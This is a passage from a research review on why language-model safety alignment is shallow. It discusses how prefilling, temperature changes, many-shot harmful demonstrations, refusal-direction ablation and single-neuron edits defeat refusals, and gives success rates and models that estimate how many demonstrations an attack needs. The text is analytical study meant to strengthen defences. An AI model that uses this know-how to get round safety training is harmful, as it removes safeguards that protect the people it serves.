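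Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns the point about reinforcement learning into a theorem. Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first t tokens. Position t then contributes the following to the gradient, the quantity that determines how training changes the weights:

E[Cov(h_t, ∇ log P(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}))]

∇ log P is the change in the weights that would make token y_t more likely. The covariance is over the possible next tokens, and E averages over the text that the model writes up to that point. If the expected harm is the same whichever token comes next, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which no token changes the expected harm. On this account, shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard training objective, so better optimization would not deepen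 it.

This conclusion assumes that the opening settles whether the answer is harmful. But many judges would call an answer safe if it began harmfully, then broke off and refused. In that case, the next token would still matter, and the covariance would not be zero. The signal would still be weak, but the reason would be that E weights each opening by its probability under the model. If the model begins a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, training almost never reaches the tokens that follow. Qi and colleagues gave this explanation, which implies that training could reach later tokens if developers supplied the harmful openings themselves.

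Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation that also covers supervised training. The training loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the opening of a refusal has a probability of 0.01, its loss is 4.6. Once the opening is in place, the base model can already finish the refusal, so a later token might have a probability of 0.99 and a loss of 0.01, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn from it.

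The proof assumes that later tokens have probabilities close to 1, but their measured average was about 0.5. A token with that probability has a loss of 0.69, so later tokens should still provide some training signal. The measurements support a weaker version of the argument, in which training changes the opening of a response most and the rest somewhat less.

Two papers propose other explanations. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the concentration in early tokens to next-token prediction, because early tokens influence every later prediction and so affect many terms of the loss. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, found that the signal distinguishing preferred from rejected answers in the training data often lies in their early tokens. If the data are the main cause, changing the training set or answer format should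 move the concentration, whereas it should be hard to avoid if next-token prediction is the cause.

### Deeper changes in newer models

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which someone had removed the built-in refusals. They retrained each model with direct preference optimization on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. They then took 200 unsafe answers and measured how much less likely training had made each token:

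δ(t) = log P_before(y_t) − log P_after(y_t)

Between positions 20 and 100, δ averaged 3.3 across the three models. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual in this field, a typical token became about 27 times less likely. So standard preference training can affect tokens well past the opening, probably because this method trains on complete harmful answers, not only on what the model would write itself.

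The deeper change gave limited protection. Training lowered the success rate of prefilling from 82–89% to 41.6% on Llama, 60.0% on Qwen and 34.2% on Yi. A model can avoid the exact words of a harmful answer and still give a harmful answer in other words, so a large divergence late in an answer does not prove that the model would refuse there. When Kumar and colleagues ordered the training examples by difficulty, the average δ rose to 9.0 and prefilling succeeded less often, so a higher δ does tend to accompany a lower success rate.

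The training format also affects these comparisons. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation before deciding whether to answer. It compares this model with an unaligned one that also writes an assessment first, which removes much of the difference in style. The two models diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly near the token that states the decision, and the divergence then faded. Both differed from the base model throughout, which confirms that comparing a model with its base version partly measures differences in format. The fading suggests that the rest of the answer still depends on an earlier decision, though that decision no longer comes at the first token.

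*SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety and reports that its divergence from the base model stays high throughout answers to safety questions and low on general ones. This is the opposite of the Llama-2 pattern. However, a model that writes long safety reasoning will differ from its base version at every step of that reasoning. Showing that it also resists continuing a harmful answer that has already begun would require measuring divergence on harmful answers, as the Llama-2 comparison did.

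Lyu and colleagues argue that deeper safety training helps but is not enough. They found that inserting harmful text into a refusal already under way can still turn it into a harmful answer. On their account, a model tends to continue the most recent text at any point in its answer. This is consistent with the strong effect of recent text in the experiments on demonstrations and role markers.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

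Shallow alignment is about where in an answer alignment changes the model's output. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the broader claim that alignment mostly teaches a pretrained model a format. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) first stated this hypothesis in *LIMA* and tested it by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 examples. People rated the fine-tuned model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

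The safety results were weaker. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples involved toxic or malicious requests. The model answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only six of the 10 that had malicious intent.

Lin and colleagues generated answers with an aligned model and checked how its base version ranked each token. The base model ranked the aligned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic words, such as "However", and words used in refusals and warnings.

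These figures can make the two models seem more alike than they are. The base model predicted each token from the aligned model's answer up to that point, so after a refusal opening it only had to continue the refusal. Two models could agree on nearly every token in this test and still give opposite answers when each generates its own from the start.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the superficial changes alignment makes from the deeper ones. They retrained only the final layer of a base model, which converts the model's internal processing into token scores, to imitate the aligned model. They compared this with two methods that take fewer resources, training on LIMA's examples and using a prompt by Lin and colleagues that contains a system message and three example answers. The table shows results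 for Llama-2-7B. A harm score of 1 is the safest.

| Version | Harm score, AdvBench | Correct answers, school mathematics | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.84 | 3.7% | 34% |
| Base, trained on LIMA's examples | 4.63 | 5.8% | 42% |
| Base, with the three-example prompt | 1.29 | 4.9% | 41% |
| Base, with a retrained final layer | 1.00 | 14.0% | 66% |
| Aligned (Llama-2-7B-Chat) | 1.00 | 23.0% | 68% |

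Giving the base model a new final layer was enough to match the aligned model's safety on plain requests, but not its performance on mathematics, so refusal fits the superficial alignment hypothesis better than reasoning does. The base model's earlier layers must already have distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent, because the final layer can only use the information they pass to it. The new layer also removed nearly all the divergence from the aligned model in roughly the first 10 tokens, but more remained in later tokens.

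The model trained on LIMA's examples became more harmful than the base model. Evidently, training a model in the format of a helpful assistant can also make it better at answering harmful requests, so the format alone does not produce refusals.

In response to critics such as Lambert, who point to the large gains from further training, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give the hypothesis a more precise definition. They measure how complex a task is by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it:

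C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given a model with weights θ

Under the hypothesis, access to a pretrained model makes this program much shorter for many difficult tasks. For some tasks, programs of about 151 kilobytes achieved strong performance. Pretrained models often needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best scores, while models with further training needed far smaller ones. Pretraining can therefore make an ability available, while later training makes it much easier to use.

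The experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not refusal. A program that began every answer with a refusal would be only a few bytes long, but it would fail any task that also rewarded helpful answers. The relevant program must distinguish requests to refuse from requests to answer, and its length is the one to measure.

### Sampling and demonstrations

Shallow alignment explains much of why changing the decoding settings can undo safety training. Sampling occasionally produces an opening other than a refusal, and the model continues from there. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful openings, the success rate of attacks that varied the decoding settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI requests.

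But most unusual openings do not lead to a harmful answer. Howard and colleagues found that raising the temperature changes the wording of refusals more than their number. A harmful prefill is a more severe test because it replaces the refusal with the start of a harmful answer.

Demonstrations are harder to explain with shallow alignment. Qi and colleagues apply the idea to prefilling, optimized prompts, sampling and fine-tuning, but not to demonstrations. A prefill supplies the first tokens of the answer, where safety training has its largest effect, whereas after demonstrations the model still generates those tokens itself. Shallow alignment can explain why a compliant opening leads to a compliant answer, but not why earlier dialogues make that opening likely.

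The first token may not determine whether a model refuses. In Dai and Patel's tests, Llama-3.1-8B often began its response with the "Answer:" label copied from the demonstrations and then refused anyway.

Demonstrations in the prompt can also create much of the refusal behavior that safety training normally provides, as well as remove it. The three-example prompt lowered the Llama-2-7B base model's harm score from 3.84 to 1.29 without any safety training.

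Repeating the token-by-token comparison with harmful demonstrations in the prompt would help show how the demonstrations interact with safety training. If they cancel its effect, the aligned model's odds of refusing should move toward the base model's as more demonstrations are added. If they instead increase compliance independently of safety training, the odds of refusing should fall by a similar factor in both models.

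## Experiments that look inside the network

Harmful demonstrations might lead a model to comply with a harmful request in either of two ways. They might keep the network from registering that the request is harmful, or the network might register the harm and answer anyway. Researchers can't distinguish these from output probabilities, so they record the network's activations while it processes a prompt, and sometimes change them to see how the answer changes.

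### Activations and the residual stream

Inside the network, each token has a list of numbers, 3,584 of them in Qwen2.5-7B. The list starts by representing only the token itself. At each of the model's 28 layers, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, other units process each position separately, and the network adds the results to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into a score for each possible next token.

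A list of numbers can also describe a point in a space with one axis per number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across those numbers. Many researchers suspect that networks represent concepts such as sentiment or truth as directions, which would make it possible to measure, remove or add a concept.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average activations:

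r = average activation (harmful) − average activation (harmless)

They computed this difference at each layer, for each template token after the instruction, and kept the candidate that had the most effect on refusal in a separate set of instructions. To remove the direction, they subtracted from each activation x the part that lies along r:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, and x · r̂ measures how far x extends in the direction of r. If x were just the two numbers (3, 2) and r̂ lay along the first axis, the result would be (0, 2).

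The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma-7B replied that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, so the drop in refusals was not due to general damage to the models.

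Measuring an activation's component along a direction shows only that the activation contains some information. Removing that component tests whether the model's behaviour depends on the information, and adding the direction tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Arditi and colleagues ran both causal tests, but neither shows what the direction represents. They acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

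Their results on HarmBench also suggest that the direction is not the only thing that prevents harmful answers. The table gives the share of requests that led to a harmful answer after the direction was removed, with and without each model's default system prompt.

| Model | With system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
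| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's system prompt is a safety prompt, while Qwen's is minimal. With the safety prompt, Llama 2 gave few harmful answers even after the refusal direction was removed, so the prompt must work at least partly through another mechanism. Arditi and colleagues found that the prompt's content did not fully explain the difference between the two model families, which may also respond differently to system prompts in general.

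### More than one direction

An average difference includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of instructions, some of which may be unrelated to refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) instead optimized a direction to control refusal while changing the answers to harmless requests as little as possible. Removing this direction had smaller side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 unmodified, 52.8 with the average-difference direction removed and 56.7 with the optimized one removed.

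They also found whole regions of directions that control refusal. Each region is a cone, made up of every combination of a few basic directions b₁ to bₙ with weights λ that are zero or positive:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

Removing any direction in the cone weakens refusal, so the remaining directions can't fully make up for its loss.

Two directions at right angles may still interact, because removing one at an early layer can change how strongly the other appears later. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that stay unaffected when another is removed, and found several. This is good evidence against a single refusal direction, but weaker evidence about how models normally refuse, because an optimized direction can control behaviour when researchers manipulate it even if it has little effect during normal operation.

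Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as lacking an ability or needing more information. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, and those for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for missing abilities or unclear requests. Yet adding any of the directions had much the same effect, making models refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The study attributes this to a core of features that all 11 kinds share, with additional features shaping the style of each.

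Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a refusal direction computed in one language works in others, which is evidence that safety refusals share a common mechanism across languages.

### Harmful requests that the model answers anyway

The average-difference method can't easily separate harm from refusal, because models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by studying cases where a model answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

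One study compared activations at two positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model answered were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens, they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. Activations at the first position therefore mainly reflect whether a request is harmful, and those at the second whether the model will refuse it. This agrees with the finding by Leong and colleagues that the template region is important.

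To test for causal effects, Zhao and colleagues took harmless instructions and added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Without the extra question, adding either direction made the model refuse harmless instructions.

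*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* concludes that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment of harm. But "No" is also a word of refusal, so the direction might favour it whatever the judgment. When a reader of the researchers' post about the paper pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer, the reply was that the direction may be shallow and mostly elicit refusal words. The test does show that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, but answers unrelated to refusal, such as "A" and "B", would make the result easier to interpret.

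*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two were most similar around layer 12 and nearly at right angles by layer 27. Researchers who look only at middle layers could therefore mistake them for a single direction.

They also examined three kinds of prompt that had drawn harmful answers from the model. The first lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, the second lowered the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal high, and the third lowered both. The second kind is hard to explain if the refusal signal alone determines whether the model refuses, because that signal was present before the answer began and the model still complied.

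For two of the three kinds, both signals became strong once the model was writing the harmful answer, but the model kept writing. Chua and colleagues describe this as recognition that comes too late. The measurement supports only the narrower claim that the activations reflect the harmful text, which by then is part of the model's input.

Restoring refusal with the harm signal is harder than using it to detect harmful requests. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a monitor based on the signal caught every harmful request with no false alarms, but the most effective settings for adding the signal to the activations also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless requests.

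### What pretraining contributes

A model that can represent harm without refusing may have learned to represent it before safety training. In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) found that changing a single neuron could suppress refusal in seven models. They also found that in the four models with public base versions, the same neuron already largely separated harmful from harmless requests before safety training.

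A 2026 post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, tracked internal signals of harm through the training of Olmo 3 7B. Directions taken from late in pretraining had a modest effect on refusal in the finished chat model, while directions from any stage after pretraining had a much stronger effect. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a usable signal of harm, which later training connects more strongly to behaviour.

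Pretraining also affects which prompts defeat a model's refusals. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 base models with one billion weights each. The base models came from 25 pretraining datasets, with three runs per dataset that differed only in random seed. They then repeated the safety training with the examples in a different order, which gave 150 models in total. They tested each model on about 3,200 prompts designed to get around refusal, sampling 20 answers per prompt.

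For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between the two models' non-refusal rates across prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rates rose and fell together perfectly.

| What differed between the two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Order of the safety-training examples | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and data | 0.779 |

Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts. A new pretraining run on the same data changed which prompts the models failed on far more than reordering the safety examples did. Safety training therefore builds on features that vary by chance from one pretraining run to another. Both models in each pair had the same safety examples, so the comparison does not show that the content of safety training matters less than pretraining.

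### One request after one to 16 demonstrations

Harmful demonstrations change how a model internally represents the request that follows them. Chen and colleagues, who proposed a single safe demonstration as a defence, measured this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They first ran each model on separate harmful and harmless prompts and found the two axes along which the activations varied most. These axes largely separated the two kinds of prompt. They then placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before one fixed harmful request and plotted the final token's activations on the same axes.

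With one demonstration, the points lay mostly among the harmful prompts. With 2, 4 and 8, they moved steadily towards the harmless prompts, and with 16 they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side. Both models showed this pattern, so each extra demonstration seems to have a small effect that accumulates.

The movement in the plot could be a loss of refusal, with the harmfulness signal still intact at the end of the request. The final token of a chat prompt is normally a template token, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations at that position cluster by whether the model will refuse. Measuring the same request at both positions would distinguish a loss of refusal from a failure to register the request as harmful.

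The experiment is also correlational, so the movement may accompany compliance without causing it. The plot has only two axes and leaves out most of the 4,096 numbers that Llama-3.1-8B computes for each token. Prompts with more demonstrations are longer, and the published plot doesn't compare them with harmless demonstrations of the same length. A causal test would give the model 16 demonstrations, reset this part of its activations to the values they have after one demonstration, and check whether the model refuses again. Chen and colleagues go further and argue that demonstrations act like fine-tuning, but their argument relies on a mathematical approximation.

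### Heads that copy wrong answers

Experiments that remove parts of a network give causal evidence of how demonstrations take effect, though on a simpler task. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models up to 40 labelled examples of tasks such as judging sentiment or sorting news by topic. In some prompts, all the labels were wrong in a consistent way; in a toy task, for example, every vegetable might be labelled "sport".

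The researchers converted the activations after each layer into a prediction, as if the network had ended there. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong examples. After a certain depth, which was much the same across tasks for a given model, wrong examples made the predictions worse. With wrong examples, stopping the network partway therefore gave better answers than running all of it.

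They then switched off different parts of the later layers. The table gives the average accuracy over 14 tasks when all the examples had wrong labels.

| Model | Complete network | Late attention heads off | Other late units off | All late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

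Switching off the late attention heads recovered nearly all of the improvement in GPT-J, but in GPT-NeoX none of the changes was larger than the statistical uncertainty.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect in GPT-J to five heads, about 1% of the total. When the new item was a vegetable, these heads attended to the labels after earlier vegetables and made those labels more likely. Switching them off reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by an average of 38.9%, and accuracy with correct examples fell only slightly. Switching off five random heads barely helped. The researchers chose the five heads using only the toy task, so the selection doesn't explain their effect on the other tasks.

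More than half of the gap remained. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) later identified two more groups of heads that help process false examples. It also found that heads of this kind contribute to useful abilities, such as solving ciphers and adding in base 8, so switching them off as a defence could make a model less capable.

These experiments did not involve refusal, and copying a label is much simpler than writing an answer to a new harmful request. A demonstration about fraud does not contain the answer to a question about weapons, so to comply, the model has to pick up something more general, such as that the assistant answers whatever it is asked. Dai and Patel found that Llama often copied the "Answer:" label and still refused, which suggests that copying the format and complying depend on partly separate processes.

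Attention also matters when a prompt suppresses refusal without demonstrations. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. Adding a computed string of tokens after the request shifted these heads' attention away from the request and weakened the refusal signal, while a random string of the same length did not. They tested only one string in one model, but demonstrations might shift attention in the same way.

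### Refusal before the first word

A model's activations indicate whether it will refuse before it writes anything. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations h at the last token of the prompt:

s = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ converts the result to a probability. The classifier learned from 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, to predict whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding. On a separate set of 500 prompts, the classifier scored a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered prompt more than 99% of the time for all seven models.

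The classifier may be detecting harmful prompts rather than a decision to refuse. In such a set of prompts, the model refuses most of the harmful ones and answers most of the harmless ones, so a classifier that detected only harm would also score well. A stricter test would be whether the classifier can predict which harmful prompts the model answers.

The same researchers were able to sort harmful prompts into ten categories using the last token's activations in Qwen2.5-7B. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the sorting scored 0.937 at layer 22 and 0.903 at the start of the network. Information can therefore be readable before the network has done most of its processing.

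Howard and colleagues also examined the layer at which refusal words appear, by converting each layer's activations into a prediction as Halawi and colleagues had done. In 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, "sorry" did not become the top prediction until layer 22 or 23 of 28. They note that this does not identify where in the network the refusal is determined.

These findings are compatible with shallow alignment. The first token of an answer depends on the activations at the end of the prompt, so safety training can change how the network processes the prompt and still affect mainly the start of the output.

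Prefilling a model's answer with a harmful opening leaves the prompt's activations unchanged, because each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. Later tokens can still draw on the prompt's activations through attention. Even so, prefilling often led Llama-2-7B-Chat to give harmful answers in the tests by Qi and colleagues. A strong refusal signal at the end of the prompt evidently does not keep a model refusing if the answer has already begun differently.

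Changing the temperature also leaves the prompt's activations unchanged, and it affects later activations only after the model samples a different token. In Qwen2.5-7B, 43% of samples at a temperature of 2 diverged from the greedy refusal within four tokens. A feature associated with refusal was active at 41.4% of the first four positions at a temperature of 2, compared with 48.7% at a temperature of 1, while control features did not change. Demonstrations act earlier because they can change the activations from which the model computes its first token.

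## Mathematical accounts of why demonstrations outweigh safety training

A model that refuses nearly every harmful request may comply if the prompt includes enough harmful demonstrations before the request. Several groups have written equations to predict how many demonstrations that takes and how much safety training can raise that number. In most of these accounts, safety training sets the starting odds of refusal and each demonstration shifts them.

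### A mixture of two modes

The usual starting point treats the model as a mixture of two modes. In the harmful mode the assistant answers harmful requests, and in the safe mode it refuses them. The probability of any text s is then

P(s) = λ P_H(s) + (1 − λ) P_S(s)

P_H and P_S are the probabilities of the text under the harmful and safe modes, and λ is the weight of the harmful mode before any prompt. Safety training makes λ small.

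A harmful demonstration d is more probable in the harmful mode than in the safe one, so by Bayes' rule it raises the harmful mode's weight. After n demonstrations, the log-odds of the harmful mode are

L = log(λ / (1 − λ)) + log(P_H(d₁) / P_S(d₁)) + … + log(P_H(dₙ) / P_S(dₙ))

The first term comes from training, and each later term is the evidence from one demonstration. With natural logarithms, evidence is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The probability of the harmful mode is 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

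Suppose λ is one in a million, which gives starting log-odds of −13.8, and each demonstration adds one nat.

| Demonstrations | Log-odds | Probability of the harmful mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | −8.8 | 0.01% |
| 10 | −3.8 | 2% |
| 14 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 18 | 4.2 | 98% |

A tester who stopped at five demonstrations would see almost no effect, even though the odds had already risen 148-fold. Safety training that made λ another thousand times smaller would delay the change by only about seven demonstrations, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9.

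None of this requires the network to carry out Bayesian calculations internally. A language model assigns a probability to every text, and if someone splits that distribution into two weighted parts, a prompt changes the weights exactly according to Bayes' rule. The doubtful assumptions are about the parts, for example that each keeps behaving the same way as the dialogue grows.

### A theorem and its three assumptions

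Wei and colleagues, who tested up to 20 harmful demonstrations on GPT-4, proved a bound on the number needed. They make three assumptions:

1. Both modes give each request the same probability, so only the answers carry evidence.
2. Within a mode, earlier dialogue does not affect the answer to the current request.
3. For every harmful request, the harmful mode's most probable answer is likelier in that mode than in the safe one, by a log-ratio greater than some Δ above zero. The same holds in reverse for the safe mode's answer.

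Under these assumptions, the expected harmfulness of the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, comes within ε of the harmful mode's level once the number of demonstrations k satisfies

k ≥ (log 2 + log(1/λ) + log(1/ε)) / Δ

For λ = 10⁻⁶, Δ = 1 nat and ε = 0.02, the bound is 19 demonstrations, close to the 18 in the table.

For safe demonstrations, the theorem replaces log(1/λ) with log(1/(1 − λ)), which is almost zero for an aligned model. Wei and colleagues connect this to their finding that one or two safe demonstrations were enough as a defence. But this half of the theorem assumes that nobody has attacked the model yet, so the safe mode already has nearly all the weight. After 18 harmful demonstrations, the log-odds of the harmful mode are 4.2, and bringing its weight back below 2% would take nine safe demonstrations of equal strength.

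If requests carry no evidence about the mode and both modes answer harmless requests alike, benign demonstrations should have no effect. This was roughly true of OLMo in Dai and Patel's tests, but benign demonstrations lowered compliance in Llama and Gemma. In these two models, either harmless requests are more typical of the safe mode, which would contradict the assumption that requests carry no evidence, or the two modes answer them differently.

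The second assumption is false for style, since Llama's refusals often copied a label from the demonstrations. This assumption also implies that a demonstration contributes the same evidence wherever it appears, so order should not matter. But in three of the four models Dai and Patel tested, harmful demonstrations worked much better at the end of the prompt.

Under the third assumption, every harmful demonstration raises the chance of an answer to any harmful request. On Claude 2.0, however, demonstrations about discrimination alone failed to produce answers about deception. A mixture with more than two modes can explain this. Suppose one mode answers only questions about discrimination and has a weight of one in 100,000, while another answers anything and has a weight of one in a million. Demonstrations about discrimination support both equally, so the narrow mode stays ten times as likely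 as the general one. The chance of an answer about deception therefore never exceeds one in 11, however many of these demonstrations the prompt contains. A demonstration on another topic favours the general mode, which fits the finding that varied sets of demonstrations succeeded.

### Falling evidence per demonstration

If every demonstration added the same evidence, each would raise the log-odds of a harmful answer by the same amount. As a rough check, the table shows the average gain in log-odds per demonstration, in nats, calculated from the AdvBench success rates that Wei and colleagues measured. A dash means a rate was zero or missing, so the gain cannot be calculated.

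| Demonstrations | Vicuna-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 2.15 | – |
| From 1 to 5 | 0.56 | – |
| From 5 to 10 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| From 10 to 15 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| From 15 to 20 | – | 0.03 |

The gains shrink in both models. Averaging could cause some of this, because the easy requests succeed first and leave the hard ones. There may also be a ceiling, since a model in the harmful mode can still give an answer that the judge does not count. Zhang and colleagues, who tested demonstrations on GPT-5.4, allow for a ceiling with the formula

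P(harmful answer) = p_S + (p_H − p_S) × P(harmful mode)

Here p_S and p_H are the chances of a harmful answer in each mode. If, for GPT-4, p_H were 82% and p_S were zero, the three gains in its column would be 0.93, 0.61 and 0.22 nats, so they would still fall, but less steeply.

### Counter-evidence and repetition

Zhang and colleagues also extend the sum of evidence to prompts that mix different kinds of demonstration:

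L = log(λ / (1 − λ)) + Σ aᵢ − Σ bⱼ − Σ rᵢⱼ

Each harmful demonstration adds aᵢ, and each benign one (refusals included) subtracts bⱼ. The last term subtracts rᵢⱼ for every pair of harmful demonstrations whose evidence overlaps, as it might for two from the same category of harm.

If the harmful mode always produces a harmful answer and the safe mode never does, their measurements suggest that each of the first four harmful demonstrations added about 0.23 nats in Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.31 in GPT-5.4. Adding four benign demonstrations then subtracted about 0.08 nats per demonstration in Gemini and less than 0.01 in GPT-5.4. The framework can describe both models only because b can differ between them, so it does not predict which models benign examples will protect.

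The repetition term matches the finding that varied demonstrations work better, but it does not follow from Bayes' rule. It also cannot hold for long prompts, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of demonstrations. If each demonstration adds one nat and each pair subtracts 0.1, the total peaks at 5.5 nats with 10 or 11 demonstrations and falls back to zero at 21. A prompt with more than 21 harmful demonstrations would then make the model safer than a prompt with none. Zhang and colleagues apply the term to prompts of a fixed size, which avoids this problem.

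They also looked for the two modes inside a network. They collected internal activations (hidden states) from Qwen3-VL-8B's responses under different sets of demonstrations and reduced them to fewer dimensions. They then fitted mixtures of one to four bell-shaped clusters and compared the mixtures using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that decreases with a closer fit and increases with extra parameters, so lower is better.

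| Clusters | BIC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,988 |
| 2 | 96,813 |
| 3 | 100,323 |
| 4 | 104,936 |

Two clusters scored best, but the margin depends on a large penalty for each added cluster. Adding a cluster can't worsen the best possible fit, so the penalty must be at least 4,613 points, the amount the score rose from three clusters to four. The third cluster raised the score by only 3,510 points, so it must have improved the fit by at least 1,100. A different number of dimensions would change the penalty and perhaps which number of clusters scored best.

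Two clusters would also be weak evidence for two modes. They could arise because the researchers supplied two kinds of demonstration, or because refusals and answers are different kinds of text. In the mixture model, each mode has fixed probabilities and demonstrations change only the weights, which is a stronger claim than that two clusters exist.

### The measured power law

Anil and colleagues took a more empirical approach and fitted a curve to the probability of particular harmful answers after n demonstrations:

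−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log-probability, and K is the level it approaches as n grows. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. C sets the line's height, which the researchers call the intercept, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls.

They interpret the intercept as the likelihood of a harmful answer with no demonstrations, but the formula is infinite at n = 0, and C + K is its value after one demonstration. The exponent measures how quickly the model learns from the prompt. If it were zero, extra demonstrations would have no effect.

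The table gives the average negative log-probability, in nats, for two invented models with K = 0 and α = 0.5.

| Demonstrations | C = 20 | C = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 16 | 5 | 10 |
| 64 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 256 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

A value of 5 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.7%. The first model reaches it with 16 demonstrations and the second with 64, so doubling C quadruples the number needed. In general, doubling C multiplies the number by 2^(1/α), which is 2 when α is 1 and 16 when α is 0.25. The safety training that Anil and colleagues studied mainly raised C and left α almost unchanged, so the attack needed more demonstrations but still worked.

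Anil and colleagues analysed a simplified model of induction heads to check whether in-context learning should follow a power law in general. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came after it. Two mechanisms in the model produced power laws, but they left it to later work to check whether either one operates in real networks.

### Two curves that should not agree

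The mixture model and the power law predict different curves. In the mixture, the negative log-probability of the harmful mode is log(1 + e^(−L)). This falls by a constant amount per demonstration while L is far below zero, then shrinks exponentially once L is well above zero. The table compares the earlier example, in which λ is one in a million, with a power law that has the same starting value, α = 0.5 and K = 0.

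| Demonstrations | Mixture | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 64 | 0.0000000000000000000002 | 1.6 |

At 64 demonstrations, the mixture is practically certain to be in its harmful mode, but the power law gives a typical harmful answer a probability of about 20%. Including the floor K does not resolve this conflict, because the mixture would still approach that floor exponentially.

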